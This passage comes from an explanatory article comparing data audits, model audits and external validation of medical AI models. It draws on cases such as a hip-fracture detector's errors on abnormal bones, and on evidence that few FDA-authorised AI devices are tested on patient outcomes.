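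The study also doesn't show the effect of each remedy, because the second model combined two of them. Sending only the flagged records to that model changed almost nothing, since just 1% of the test records were flagged. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An withdrew an earlier claim that the workflow improved both accuracy and fairness because they could not reproduce it, and their openness makes this a useful negative result. It provides little evidence about confounders such as a scanner, however, because the dataset pools records from 130 hospitals without naming them and so can't be tabulated by hospital.

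### Auditing the trained model

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, start from a finished AI system and ask how it could harm patients. Their audit has five steps:

1. State what the system is for and what effect it should have on patients.
2. Map the clinical task, list the ways the system could fail, and rank them by measures such as severity and frequency.
3. Collect the model, its documentation, test data and earlier results.
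4. Read individual errors, compare results between groups, and try difficult or altered inputs.
5. Decide how to reduce the risks, and plan the next audit.

One example is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its overall error rate was 2.5%, but the auditor read through the errors and found that many came from patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease. The auditor then labelled all such cases and found an error rate of 50% among them. Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model* reports that the model had performed exceptionally well in external validation. The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) adds that its sensitivity fell at the threshold chosen in advance.

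A data auditor would probably have missed the problem with abnormal bones, because nobody had recorded them. The 50% figure is imprecise because the group is small, and Liu and colleagues want such findings confirmed in a larger sample.

Hospitals can also act on an audit when they can't change the model. They can have a person check its answers, stop using it for certain patients, or withdraw it. For the hip model, the proposed response was more monitoring and possibly excluding patients with deformed hips. That would prevent errors, but Liu and colleagues warn that such exclusions could create a two-tier system in which some groups get worse care.

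### What each check can catch

External validation is good at exposing problems nobody suspected, because it doesn't require knowing in advance what might be wrong. Most of the models in a systematic review cited by *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* did worse on outside data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test is less demanding when the outside data resemble the original data. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* therefore counts it as true external validation only if the scanners, protocols, patients or health system differ.

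| Fault | Data audit | Model audit | External validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can verify that the patients exist | Yes | No | Poor scores at most, with no explanation |
| The scanner predicts the diagnosis at the original hospital only | Yes, if someone recorded the scanner | Yes, if the auditor compares patients on the same scanner | Yes, but not the cause |
| The scanner predicts the diagnosis at both hospitals | Yes, if someone recorded the scanner | Yes, if the auditor compares patients on the same scanner | No |
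| The model fails on rare anatomy | Rarely | Yes | Only if someone studies the errors |
| The network handles the edge of an image badly | No | Yes | Only if someone studies the errors |
| Patients or equipment differ at a new hospital | No | Only with data from there | Yes |

No single check covers everything in the table, and passing a check once is not enough. *From bedside to bench* argues that no tool is ever fully validated, because patients and medical practice change. *Toward universal representations of the living* reports, for example, that models predicting kidney injury kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their risk estimates became steadily less accurate.

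### How many devices are tested on patient outcomes?

Good results in all three checks don't establish that patients do better when doctors use a model. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence of that for all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025, and linked 34 to registered trials. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 of the 34, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but three of the trials.

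The true numbers are probably higher. The team found trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so it would have missed any that the summaries don't link to, and companies may have unpublished studies. The team also didn't compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, which often reach the market without such trials too. But even ten times as many outcome trials would cover only about 2% of the devices, so outcome trials will not catch most of the faults that developers' own checks miss.

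Faults do reach patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis model used in more than half of US hospitals that missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all inpatients. Outside researchers measured this only after hospitals had adopted the model.

### Should a data audit come first?

The two Kaggle tables of unknown origin support researchers such as Drenkow and Sadeghsalehi, who want data audited before training. The tables led to 125 published studies, and one check of their source would have been enough to question them all. An early check can also stop a project that can't work. *A Bias-Aware Analytic Framework for Real-World Data with AI-Audited Workflows* reports that early checks in a study of opioid orders for 16,734 children with cancer showed the records couldn't give a valid estimate of the total daily dose.

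Later tests also depend on facts that only the people collecting the data can record. *Machine Learning for Health* notes that auditors often can't find out why a model does badly because metadata, such as the type of device that made each measurement, is missing. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* stresses that a hospital's local test set must be representative and have reliable answers, so testing a model at the hospital that will use it still requires a data audit.

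Others prioritize testing models where they will be used. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls for tests at every clinical site before a model goes live, followed by regular checks. One way to do this is silent validation, in which the model runs on current patients but its predictions don't influence their care. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends it as an intermediate step. The strongest evidence for this view is the hip model's 50% error rate and the drift in the kidney models, since no audit of the training data would have predicted either.

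Liu and colleagues go further and call access to the complete training data "a low priority" for their audit, because errors on the training set often have little to do with errors in use. That is a good reason not to spend time on a model's training errors, but a weaker argument against a table of diagnoses by scanner, which doesn't involve the model's errors. They also consider datasheets extremely valuable, because the make-up of the training data can suggest where a model will fail, so they value information about the training data more than "a low priority" implies.

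The worry that an early audit will become a formality is harder to dismiss. *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Borfitz, 2026) quotes Leo Anthony Celi, a doctor and researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author of the device count, who calls much current reporting "performative" and says checklists aren't enough because "humans are natural gamers". The JMIR AI workflow shows that this can easily happen even with honest authors, because two of its four stages were described but not implemented. The EU's AI Act also leaves room for superficial audits, because it requires an examination for bias but sets no method. An audit that finds no problems can also give false confidence. *A generative approach for semantic auditing of electronic health records*, which describes software that tests patient records, repeats an old warning from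 programming that tests can reveal faults but never prove their absence.

But external validation can become a formality in the same way if a developer picks a hospital much like the first. Celi also told Borfitz that people urgently need to understand where their data come from. He said FDA certification is "only 1% of what needs to happen", and that much of the rest is monitoring AI once it is in use.

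Abulibdeh, Celi and colleagues propose three stages of evidence for AI devices. Developers would first test a device on existing, representative data and report the patients' demographics. They would then run a study of at least 500 patients in normal care and, after authorisation, a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients. None of the stages includes a check of the training data for confounders. A model that relied on which scanner was used to make a diagnosis could pass the first stage if the test hospitals used their scanners in the same way as the training hospitals. The larger trial might expose the problem, but hospitals would already be using the model by then. A table of diagnoses by scanner would have shown the possible confounder before the model was trained.
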